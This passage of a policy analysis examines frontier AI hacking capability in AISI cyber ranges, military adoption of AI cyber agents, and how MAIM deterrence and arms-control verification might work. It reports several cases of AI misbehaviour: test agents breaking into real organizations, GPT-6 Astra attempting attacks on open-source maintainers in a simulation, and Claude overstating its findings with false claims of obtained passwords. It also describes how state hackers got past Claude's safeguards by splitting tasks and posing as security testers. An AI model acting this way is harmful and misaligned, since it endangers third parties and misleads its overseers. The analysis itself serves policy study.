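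AISI has better evidence for the overall trend. It estimates a "time horizon" for each model, meaning how long a human expert would need for the hardest hacking tasks the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length of solvable tasks by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than both trends predicted.

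Leaving out any one model only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger problem, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more, none would take longer than 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can therefore tell that the newest models are near or beyond the top of its scale, but not how far beyond. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do.

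### A harder range and OpenAI's Critical level

AISI built weaknesses into The Last Ones for models to find, but not into Zero Energy, a newer range that took five months to design, build and secure with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, calls it the institute's hardest range so far. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The researchers told each model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no advice on how.

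OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Even with so few runs, these results imply a true success rate of at least about three-quarters under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run cost about $50, and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

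The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A state with such a system could reveal one route into a network and look for another, which would ease the secrecy problem.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

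A company that grades its own model has an interest in the result, but outside testers also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the security firm ran with OpenAI on real systems, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Constantin reports that AISI said its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy closely matches the second route to Critical because the models were given only a goal and worked out the attack themselves, though the target was simulated.

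### What the simulations leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is human defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but nobody watches for intruders or responds to them. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A laboratory with security staff on duty around the clock would have about 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run.

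The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that an error in the range gave them more access to internal systems, though still no login credentials. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network. It had also switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. In other ways, a real company may be an easier target, because it has employees who make mistakes and old equipment that nobody maintains. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks unaided.

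Neither range requires long preparation against one chosen target. The Last Ones represents 20 hours of expert work, whereas Stuxnet's makers needed about two years and a human agent. One expert working for two years would put in about 4,000 hours, which is 7.6 doublings from 20 hours. Models would reach tasks of that length in about three years if task length doubled every 4.7 months, and in about five years if it doubled every eight. This is a crude projection. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and better hacking doesn't speed up placing a spy inside a building.

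A saboteur also has to do harm after getting in, but the Zero Energy runs ended when the model gained control. Spoiling a training run without alerting the engineers would require knowledge of how the laboratory trains its models, much as fast16's makers had to understand nuclear simulations. Cooling Tower comes closest to a physical attack, and it is relevant because data centres rely on industrial cooling and power equipment. However, it provides little evidence of how much real machinery an attack would damage or how long repairs would take.

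Of these ranges, Zero Energy most resembles an AI developer, because its fictional company keeps valuable research in a protected part of its network. But the network is small and has no cloud services, while a real developer trains its models on many thousands of chips, often in data centres owned by cloud companies. An intruder who controlled the research section could probably steal files. The test doesn't show whether a model could ruin the research from there, or how long the company would take to recover, a delay that MAIM depends on heavily.

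AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker either. Its tests show that AI can do some skilled work alone for a few hundred dollars, but not that a large intelligence agency, which already employs good hackers, would succeed with AI against a target where it would otherwise fail. The agency's most certain gain is that it could make many more attempts at once. That would matter most if it needed several successful attacks to erase a rival's lead.

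TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes how AI agents under test broke into several real organizations during 2026. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own agents acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

These accidents also matter to saboteurs, who want to keep an attack confined to its target. Socket describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks on the people who maintain open-source software, which other programmers build into their own products. An operation against an AI laboratory that strayed like this could disrupt companies worldwide, as NotPetya did. The state behind it would then have to persuade other governments that it had meant only to delay one project.

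### Whether the best saboteur is also the leader

The models in these tests are general-purpose systems that also write software and answer questions, and their hacking skill seems to improve along with their other skills. AISI compares its 4.7-month doubling time with results from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a software task AI can complete. METR's figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. If hacking skill came mainly from special training, the two trends could easily have diverged.

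This evidence is indirect, because two trends can look alike for other reasons and developers may also train their models on hacking tasks. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that hacking suits such training, because developers can generate useful data through experiments or by having AI systems practise against each other. A state that was behind in general AI might therefore partly catch up by specializing. But if most of the skill is a by-product of general AI progress, a laboratory that wants only a better programming assistant will also get a model that is better at hacking.

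This complicates MAIM, because the state with the most reason to sabotage a project is the one that has fallen behind. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was six months behind. With a gap of that size, if task length doubles every 4.7 months, the leader's models can handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower's can. If it doubles every eight months, the ratio is about 1.7. The leader can also use its better models to protect the project that the follower wants to stop.

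Whether that gap matters depends on the target. If a laboratory's defences stayed as they were, the follower would have the necessary skill half a year later, although the dangerous project might have finished by then. If the leader kept improving its defences with each new model, the follower might never have it. The change from failure to success can be abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so a follower with the older model could not have made a useful threat against that network.

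A follower could compensate for a weaker model by spending more on tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as its token budget grew and expected further gains above 100 million tokens. The follower could also combine AI with its own human hackers, steal the leader's model or threaten the supply of chips. None of these is certain to be enough, so a follower that relied on cyberattack to stop the race would have a good reason to join it by building a frontier model of its own. The leader, meanwhile, would find it easier to sabotage the follower, which makes the threat much less mutual than MAIM's name suggests.

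Supporters of MAIM can reply that the follower only needs a hacker good enough to get into a poorly secured laboratory, not the best in the world. This argument weakens if laboratories start using their own models for defence.

### How quickly the skill spreads

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones shows how long a lead in hacking lasts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model controls who uses it. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones.

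AISI thinks it may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But it warns that these models may not reproduce the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skill during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models in AISI's comparison, both come from Chinese companies, so the gap is also a rough guide to how far China's hacking AI trails America's, though Chinese laboratories may have better models that they haven't released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American test of a third Chinese model, including a benchmark for turning a known flaw into a working attack.

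If the gap stays at about half a year, the leader has a real but short advantage, and a follower, like everyone else, can expect to have today's best attacking skill fairly soon. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was a weaker attacker. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

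A wider range of attackers would make MAIM harder to manage. The proposal assumes that a few great powers threaten each other and can show restraint. If smaller states or criminal groups could also break into AI laboratories, a developer that discovered an intrusion would have more suspects. A government might retaliate against the wrong one, or ignore a warning because it mistook the intruders for thieves.

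### Defenders with the same models

AI models that can find flaws to exploit can also help defenders find and fix them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to search its own research platform for cloud configuration errors. The models found real faults, which the engineers fixed. A research platform in the cloud has more in common with an AI laboratory than most of the simulated networks do, so this small case suggests that laboratories could benefit from the same exercise.

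Scholars have argued for decades about whether hacking favours attackers or defenders. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments for each side and considered how AI might change them. He concluded that there is no general answer, because AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others. His lists are more useful for the narrower question of who has the advantage when the target is one well-funded AI laboratory.

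Several of an attacker's advantages come from usually being able to choose whom to strike, when, and what to aim for. A criminal group that fails against one hospital can try the next. A state that wants to stop a recursion has to hit one particular project before it finishes, so it loses most of these advantages. It still needs only one success, if that success does enough damage, while the defender has to stop every attempt. It also benefits when a laboratory uses the same software as thousands of other organizations, because a flaw found elsewhere may be exploitable there too.

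The defenders' advantages look stronger in an AI laboratory than in an ordinary company. The laboratory designs its own network, can monitor everything on it, and can place several barriers between an intruder and the training systems. It also has the best models before anyone else. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can find and fix flaws before a wider group of attackers can exploit them. The company that built the model can start preparing while the model is still secret.

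After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine, and most organizations do this slowly. The NCSC now advises them to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports on AI's discovery of flaws in internet-connected devices and links them to continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Owners often leave such devices running for years without updates. Faster discovery of flaws in these devices may help attackers more than defenders, since a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

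Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some experts say familiar security measures can largely control the risks of AI hacking. Haigh says the tools needed to resist AI attacks already exist and that organizations need to adopt them more urgently. Many water companies and hospitals, unlike AI laboratories, lack the money and staff to follow this advice.

Laboratories may therefore become hard to break into while much of the economy around them stays vulnerable. This would be close to the worst combination for MAIM, because a state would lose the narrow sabotage that the proposal prefers but keep a growing ability to disrupt power, water and hospitals. To deter a rival's project by hacking, it would have to threaten those services, which is deterrence by punishment and carries a greater risk of war.

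## How armed forces and intelligence agencies are adopting these systems

Governments are already buying AI for hacking, whether or not they plan to use it against a rival's AI laboratory. Their budgets and public statements help test the claim that AI built to sabotage AI projects would also add to a country's general military power. If such AI were a separate product, a government could limit it without limiting the rest of its cyber forces. The American record is detailed enough to check the claim, but the Chinese record is much less detailed.

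### What Cyber Command wants to buy

US Cyber Command defends the American military's networks and attacks those of its adversaries. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, it asked for $5 million for a new project called "AI for Cyber Operations". For fiscal 2027 it asked for $138 million, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026).

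The percentage in that headline is misleading because the first figure was so small. According to MeriTalk, the command created the project by moving $5 million out of its operations budget to try out commercial AI and organize its data. It had already set up an AI task force in 2024. MeriTalk also reported that the Pentagon wants nearly $20.5 billion for all cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027. The new sum is about 0.7% of that total, though other budget lines, some of them secret, may also pay for AI.

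In the budget documents that Breaking Defense quotes, the command divides the project among intelligence, attack, defence and shared foundations such as model training. For attack, it wants AI to help develop targets, automate planning and work out what a mission depends on. It hopes to shorten each operation and give commanders more options. It would also give its staff language models on networks at several classification levels, and copy its AI task forces across the command.

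Much of the slow work in sabotage is target development, which means learning how an adversary's system works and which parts matter. Fast16's makers apparently spent years following the software on their targets' computers. An AI system that shortened this work would be useful against a power grid, an air defence network or a data centre full of AI chips. The published list neither singles out AI laboratories nor excludes them. The American military is buying general tools that it could use against a laboratory, which supports the claim that tools for sabotaging AI projects are hard to separate from other military tools.

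However, the spending plan looks more like a few years of catching up, followed by modest running costs, than an open-ended build-up. After $138 million in fiscal 2027, the command expects to ask for $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. Plans for later years often change, and the command could pay for mature tools from other accounts, so the decline is weak evidence of restraint.

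Congress helped to start the project. Its defence act for fiscal 2023 ordered Cyber Command to write a five-year plan for using AI, and Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget* traces the project to congressional direction. In mid-November 2026, the Pentagon was still operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds programmes to the previous year's spending and blocks new ones, so Cyber Command probably did not yet have most of the $138 million requested.

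### Commercial models on secret networks

Much of the AI that Cyber Command wants already exists in commercial products. But plans for a hacking operation are secret, so operators can't type them into an ordinary chatbot. The model has to run on the government's own classified networks.

The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarizes a Politico report about a task force set up to work out how models from companies such as OpenAI and Google can run safely on networks with the highest classification. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, announced the task force in an internal email in spring 2026. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. According to Politico, the immediate reason for creating it was the arrival of models such as Claude Mythos that can find security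 flaws faster than the best human hackers.

This account comes from three unnamed people rather than an official text, but it fits what officials have since said in public. In September 2026, NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to leading developers, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026).

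Cyber Command's AI programme is less orderly than the budget documents suggest. The command appointed its first chief AI officer in late 2025 and replaced him the following September. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, quotes an unnamed command official who said that everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing. Current and former officials could not tell him where the command's AI work was centred. A rival would find it just as hard to judge American capabilities from outside, and might overestimate them.

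People still do most military cyber work. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, expects the greatest change of the next ten years to be the maturing of its human cyber specialists, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Looks to Scale, Reward Its Top Cyber Talent*. But Mark Gorak, who helps manage the Pentagon's cyber workforce, said in November 2026 that it was short of 24,000 people out of about 240,000. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (2026) reports his announcement that every cybersecurity role would now require training in AI. Shortages like this would give armed forces a reason to automate cyber work even if nobody were racing to build superintelligence.

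### What the laboratories allow

A government that buys models from private companies has to accept their terms or persuade the companies to change them. The companies have loosened their terms for military customers. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped that phrase but kept its ban on using its products to develop weapons. In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations", a phrase that leaves open whether an attack ordered by an elected government is malicious.

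In mid-2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is nearly six times Cyber Command's request for fiscal 2027, but the contracts cover many kinds of military work and the Pentagon need not spend the full amounts.

The Pentagon then pressed its suppliers to permit any lawful use. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Anthropic did not seek to exclude cyber operations, which Dario Amodei, its chief executive, listed among the military's existing uses of Claude. The term includes defence, so his statement doesn't prove that Claude was used in attacks.

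A supplier's terms are a weak limit on the use of AI for sabotage. A company that objected could lose the contract to a competitor. The government could also adapt an open-weight model, whose developer can't switch it off.

The few American companies that would be targets under MAIM would also supply American hacking tools. If China attacked an American developer's data centres to stop a recursion, it would also be attacking a military supplier, and the US government might not believe that the recursion was the reason. A more capable model would both help the NSA's hackers and bring its developer closer to automating research, so a rival watching the laboratory could not easily tell work on an arms contract from an attempt to build superintelligence.

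### How much the agents may do alone

Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of Cyber Command, has given the fullest public account of military hacking agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, nearly a dozen people under a colonel, to build AI agents for a handful of jobs, including "exploitation analyst". By October, the task force had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents. These teams defend networks, but Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said his command was applying the agents to missions that "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network" (MeriTalk, 2026).

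Humans check what Army Cyber Command's AI agents do. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the agents first practise in an isolated test environment, and human operators retrain them before letting them work on the Army's real network. Eubank said none had "strayed" so far, and that the command restricted them as it would a beginner.

This check is a commander's current practice, and he expects to relax it. Eubank told the conference that all work "right now" had a human in the loop. His staff decide from week to week which tasks an agent can do alone, and he asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons would not stop him. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it exempts cyberspace capabilities.

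Defence is moving towards autonomy faster. In October 2026 the Army was about to give two companies contracts under Project Griffin, which had attracted more than 100 proposals for software that detects intruders on Army networks and responds within limits set by human operators. Much of the Army's existing AI is also defensive and fairly modest. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article published by the Army, describes a chat interface that lets analysts question a huge store of network data in plain English. An officer quoted in the article says the new tools let one analyst "act as many". He also calls defending the Army's own networks "lethal", so the vocabulary of official announcements is a poor guide to what a system does.

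The armed services' reason for speed differs from the one in MAIM. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber forces, says that autonomous agents can cut months of reconnaissance to minutes and seconds, and that defences must move as quickly, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. That argument applies to an intruder already inside a network. A state deciding whether to sabotage a superpower's leading AI project would want more time and more people involved. But if armed forces get used to letting agents act first against intruders, they will have the means to do the same in an attack.

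### Strategies that make attack routine

The White House published its cyber strategy in March 2026. Its seven pages set out six priorities, from shaping adversaries' behaviour to promoting AI innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). Commentators agree that the strategy favours attack but differ on how new this is. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026) calls its emphasis on pre-emptive disruption a major departure. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) describes it as an evolution of a policy that began in 2018, when Cyber Command started treating cyberspace as a place of continuous competition with adversaries, and that continued under the Biden administration.

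Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025, seven years after the Pentagon adopted this approach and more than two years after Congress asked for a plan for AI, so MAIM did not start either development.

The Pentagon was supposed to turn the White House's strategy into military plans. In April 2026, Sutton told senators that the Pentagon's cyber strategy would have one objective, to deliver "the most capable, lethal and agile cyber force in the world", according to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan* (2026). The Record reported that she expected to finish it in the summer. In September, Defense One's sources expected it within a week or so. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

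Its treatment of offence is known only from previews. Sutton wants commanders to plan cyberattacks alongside air strikes, as a normal part of a campaign, and has promised a "clear and specific vision" for AI across the cyber force. The accompanying action plan has nine initiatives and 34 "lines of effort", according to a job advertisement from the defence contractor Parsons, which does not describe them.

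Recent operations suggest what officials mean by integration. In his statement to the Senate, Rudd (2026) described supporting operations in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. U.S. Cyber Command praised its personnel's part in Operation Absolute Resolve, the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. President Trump suggested that a cyberattack had blacked out Caracas during the raid. Experts told the news site CyberScoop that hackers may have been involved, but that the visible bombing could explain the blackout by itself (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Pentagon officials called Cyber Command one of the "first movers" in the war with Iran, where it targeted communications networks, according to GovCon Wire (2026).

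In both cases, the United States used hacking to support military force. This fits poorly with the argument that a state able to hack a project has less reason to bomb it. Cyber capabilities built as an alternative to force can also be used to support it. Sutton told a conference in September that cyber operations give leaders options short of armed conflict, before they turn to physical attacks, and that denying an enemy its data would also help troops once they were fighting.

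The US government is also bringing private companies into offensive cyber operations. The White House strategy promised to "unleash" companies against adversary networks. In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that lets federal law enforcement agencies work with private firms on offensive strikes against foreign hackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy*. Defense One describes the firms as vetted and the targets as cybercriminal groups. RUSI thinks such help might work against criminals but not against states. A foreign laboratory that found an intruder would also have more suspects to consider.

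### The thinner record on China

China's published defence budget contains almost no detail, so it has no counterpart to the $138 million line. The clearest official evidence is a reorganization in April 2024, when the People's Liberation Army (PLA) dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare units since the end of 2015, and created a separate Cyberspace Force. China's defence ministry described the new force's job in defensive terms, such as detecting intrusions and protecting the country's sovereignty over its networks. The government's 2019 defence white paper had predicted that "intelligent" warfare, Chinese strategists' term for warfare that relies on AI, was on the horizon.

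These documents show an interest in military AI but not what the Cyberspace Force does with it. Research papers give a little more detail. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model to answer questions on military subjects. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company said the PLA had no permission, but it had no practical way to take the model back. The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small number for this purpose, and the experiment falls far short of a system that can break into networks.

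Chinese agencies also rely on private suppliers. In February 2024, someone leaked internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that sold hacking services to Chinese police and security agencies. The documents showed a busy commercial market in stolen data and intrusion tools, but had much more about ordinary hacking than about AI. The Volt Typhoon intrusions, the best-documented case of Chinese preparation for sabotage, also seem to have needed no advanced AI.

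In November 2025, the American company Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage attacks on about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers broke into a small number of them. They got round Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was helping a security firm to test defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

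Some security researchers doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic said. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits from alarm about AI attacks. It did not publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders, so outsiders could not check its claims or its attribution. China rejected the accusation. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had first claimed thousands of requests per second.

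Some details in the report make it more believable because they reflect poorly on Anthropic's own product. Claude often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. An attacker had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Judging by the AISI tests a year later, this is probably less of a problem now.

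Even if the report is entirely accurate, it concerns spying, and it is better evidence that a state's hackers will use whichever commercial model suits them than that the PLA has built its own hacking AI. The attackers also lost their tool when Anthropic closed their accounts. A government that wanted a dependable threat against American laboratories could not build it on an American company's service, and would have a reason to develop its own models.

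### The reasons officials give

American officials say they are adopting these systems for reasons other than deterring other states' AI projects. If states were already preparing for such deterrence, their public budgets, strategies or speeches might show signs of it.

| Source of the reason | Why officials want AI or more hacking capability | How rivals' AI enters the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command's fiscal 2027 budget documents | To handle more data and respond faster than people can | China's investment in AI endangers American infrastructure |
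| White House cyber strategy, March 2026 | To disrupt threats early and raise the cost of attacking the United States | AI is a technology to promote at home |
| Sutton on the Pentagon's strategy | To give the president more options and support military campaigns | Adversaries may poison data or weaken a model's safeguards |
| Army Cyber Command | To strengthen its human workforce | Adversaries may use AI to do harm |
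| Pentagon cyber training | To prepare staff while the workforce is short | Adversaries use AI to find flaws and automate attacks |

None of these reasons is to stop another country from building a dangerous AI system. The budget documents come closest, since they cite China's spending on AI as a reason to act. But they present that spending as a danger to American networks and propose that Cyber Command use more AI itself, a response one would expect in an ordinary arms competition.

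Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly declared that it would sabotage an AI project that crossed a stated threshold. This silence is weak evidence about secret plans. A government that intended to sabotage a laboratory would have no reason to name the target in a public budget, and CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* reports that the American government is keeping much of the strategy's implementation plan secret. The silence is stronger evidence against MAIM as a working system of deterrence, because a threat can deter rivals only if they have heard it.

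The Trump administration has recently adopted "super intelligence", or "SI", as its official term for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's report on the Army. When an Army official says that bad actors might do harm with SI, he means today's AI, not the systems MAIM is about. A future document that promises to counter hostile "super intelligence" might therefore be about chatbots and phishing emails, but could easily be mistaken for a declaration about those more advanced systems.

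Existing mandates are worded broadly enough to cover action against AI projects. One goal of the $903 million programme that contained the AI project in fiscal 2026 is to deter or defeat strategic threats to American interests and infrastructure, according to HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*. An official who regarded a Chinese superintelligence project as a strategic threat could start preparing against it under the goal as written.

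### What a deterrence mission would add

That breadth supports the best defence against the charge that MAIM would militarize AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that cyber forces need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres. They think many American national security analysts already understand why a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous, and that Chinese analysts should be assumed to understand it equally well. On this view, MAIM describes a use for existing forces, and adopting it would add little to them.

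Congress, the armed forces and successive U.S. administrations built up offensive hacking and AI for reasons unrelated to MAIM, and Cyber Command would have requested its $138 million even without that proposal.

But a mandate doesn't require an agency to be ready to act, as a mission does. Today, Cyber Command could presumably try to break into a Chinese AI laboratory if the president ordered it. A declared policy of deterrence would require it to be able to succeed in any month when a recursion might begin. Commanders already ask for more cyber operations than the force can provide, and Sutton told the September conference that "the demand far exceeds the supply". Meeting a new standing requirement would mean dropping some of that work or finding new money.

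The first worry is that spending would no longer have a natural limit. Cyber Command plans to let the AI project shrink to $47 million by fiscal 2030. If the command had to maintain a believable threat against the best-defended companies, every improvement in their security would justify another budget request. The need to replace expired tools and carry out several successful attacks would also raise spending. Budget officials would have to judge whether the force could still reach a particular laboratory, rather than whether it was large enough in general.

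Sabotaging AI projects would also widen the range of targets. The operations that officials discuss most openly are against armed forces, hostile governments and criminals. An AI project is usually run by a civilian company with cloud providers, equipment suppliers and customers in other countries, and a saboteur might need access to several of them years before any crisis. Governments already spy on foreign companies, as the NSA did at Huawei, but preparing to damage them in peacetime is more serious, and the targets would include firms involved only through the supply chain.

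The strongest pressure might be to loosen the rules. Eubank can keep a human in the loop because his agents have no deadline. If analysts feared that a rival would finish a recursion in weeks, they would have a good argument for letting agents gain access in advance, giving junior commanders authority to act, and reducing guardrails sooner than experience justified. A supplier's objections would also carry less weight if officials called the rival's project a threat to national survival.

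Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that MAIM would impose new limits. They want states to agree on escalation ladders, keep discussing red lines and reserve severe sabotage for the riskiest projects. The American strategy has made offence routine without any public equivalent of those rules. If governments adopted the full proposal, a deterrence mission might restrain a capability that is growing anyway.

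However, governments could easily adopt only part of MAIM. Armed forces have budgets, staff and commanders who want a larger arsenal, whereas talks about red lines need a willing rival and a government prepared to accept limits on itself. Sutton describes building more capabilities for the president as her "one single priority", and an official in her position could cite MAIM to support it.

MAIM would probably make little difference to the American build-up in the next year or two, because the military already wants more AI than it can get. It could matter more later, when planned spending falls and commanders decide how much their AI agents may do without approval.

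## Agreements and verification that could limit the capability

A government that adopted MAIM in full would accept limits on its own spying and hacking, while one that adopted only the threat would expand both. Governments will agree to such limits only if each can tell whether its rival is complying. Arms control scholars have studied this problem for decades, mostly for warships and missiles, and their findings suggest that compliance with limits on software would be hard to verify.

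### What an inspector could recognize

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. He argued that this depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fortress can't invade anyone, so a state that builds only fortresses shows that it has no plans to attack. Peaceful states can then recognize each other by what they buy, and can agree to ban weapons that are useful mainly for attack. If the same weapon serves both purposes, peaceful and aggressive states buy the same things. The most dangerous of Jervis's four cases is the one in which attack has the advantage and observers can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

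Finished sabotage code is fairly easy to classify as offensive once someone has captured it. Stuxnet's instructions for damaging centrifuges, for example, had no defensive use. An AI model that finds weaknesses in networks is much harder to classify, because a network's defenders want the same model as its attackers. An inspector would have to know which networks its owner had used it against, and governments guard that information closely. Software for intelligence analysis is less threatening, but a program that translates a laboratory's messages can also translate an army's messages.

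Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why inspections often fail to solve such problems. An agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but the same openness may expose weaknesses that an enemy could use. In one of the paper's cases, Iraq's government had reason to fear after the 1991 Gulf War that inspectors' findings would help the United States attack it.

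Hacking tools are an extreme case of this trade-off, because a tool loses its value when the target learns how it works. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measuring a state's progress on MAIM by counting the undisclosed software flaws that could be used to disable a major AI project. A treaty might cap that number, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how a government could prove its count without revealing the flaws. An inspector who examined an intelligence agency's AI would similarly learn what the agency had intercepted and, from that, where its sources were.

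In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that technologies differ in how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and in how deeply they are built into armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart, verification needs intrusive inspections, which reveal far more than the treaty requires when the technology is also deeply integrated. Agreements are least likely when both are true. The table applies these two criteria to the technologies that matter for MAIM.

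| Technology | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How deeply is it built into civilian life? | What a treaty could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptors | Yes | Hardly at all | The number of launchers |
| Advanced AI chips | Not from the chip alone | Deeply | The number, location and ownership of chips |
| AI for hacking | Rarely, because defenders use the same models | Deeply | Conduct, such as which targets a state attacks |
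| AI for intelligence analysis | Rarely | Deeply | Very little |

If this is right, negotiators would do better to limit AI chips, or how states use their tools, than to limit the tools themselves. Governments have tried to limit how states behave in cyberspace since 2015, with poor results.

### Promises about hacking

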